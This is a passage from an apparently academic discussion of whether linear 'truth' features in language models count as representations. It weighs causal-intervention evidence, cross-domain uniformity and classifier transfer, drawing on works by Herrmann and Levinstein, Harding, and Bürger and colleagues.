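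"Changes nothing" therefore means that nothing changed in the layers and outputs someone tested. If further tests kept finding no effect, the feature would explain nothing the model does, so it would seem right to follow the accounts that require use and not say "represents". It would still be correct to say that truth is linearly readable across these sources, which is enough for the monitor.

### A feature that drives outputs in one domain only

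Suppose that changing a feature reliably changes the model's answers about cities, but the feature is unrelated to truth in chemistry. Herrmann and Levinstein would say that this feature fails uniformity. They allow that a model might track truth with different representations for different subjects. Such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation.

Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, so the feature could meet them for questions about cities. *Representation in large language models* considers this dependence on a task acceptable for Harding's purposes but undesirable in a general account of representation.

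The feature clearly represents something, so the disagreement is only about whether "truth" is the right name for it. A feature that represented whether a city is in a given country would explain the answers about cities equally well, and we would also expect it to fail in chemistry. Evidence that the model uses the feature supports the claim that the model represents something, and tests on other domains help to settle what that is.

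In *The Trilemma of Truth*, Bürger and colleagues' classifier comes closest to being an example. Its direction affected the output almost as much as sAwMIL's, but it transferred poorly between datasets. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest that it captures a causally relevant signal that does not generalise. However, the classifier was at a disadvantage in the comparison because it had trained only on true and false statements and could label a statement "neither" only by abstaining. Its low scores may therefore reflect the invented names more than the change of subject. Scoring it on the true and false statements alone would show whether its direction fails outside the domain it was trained on.
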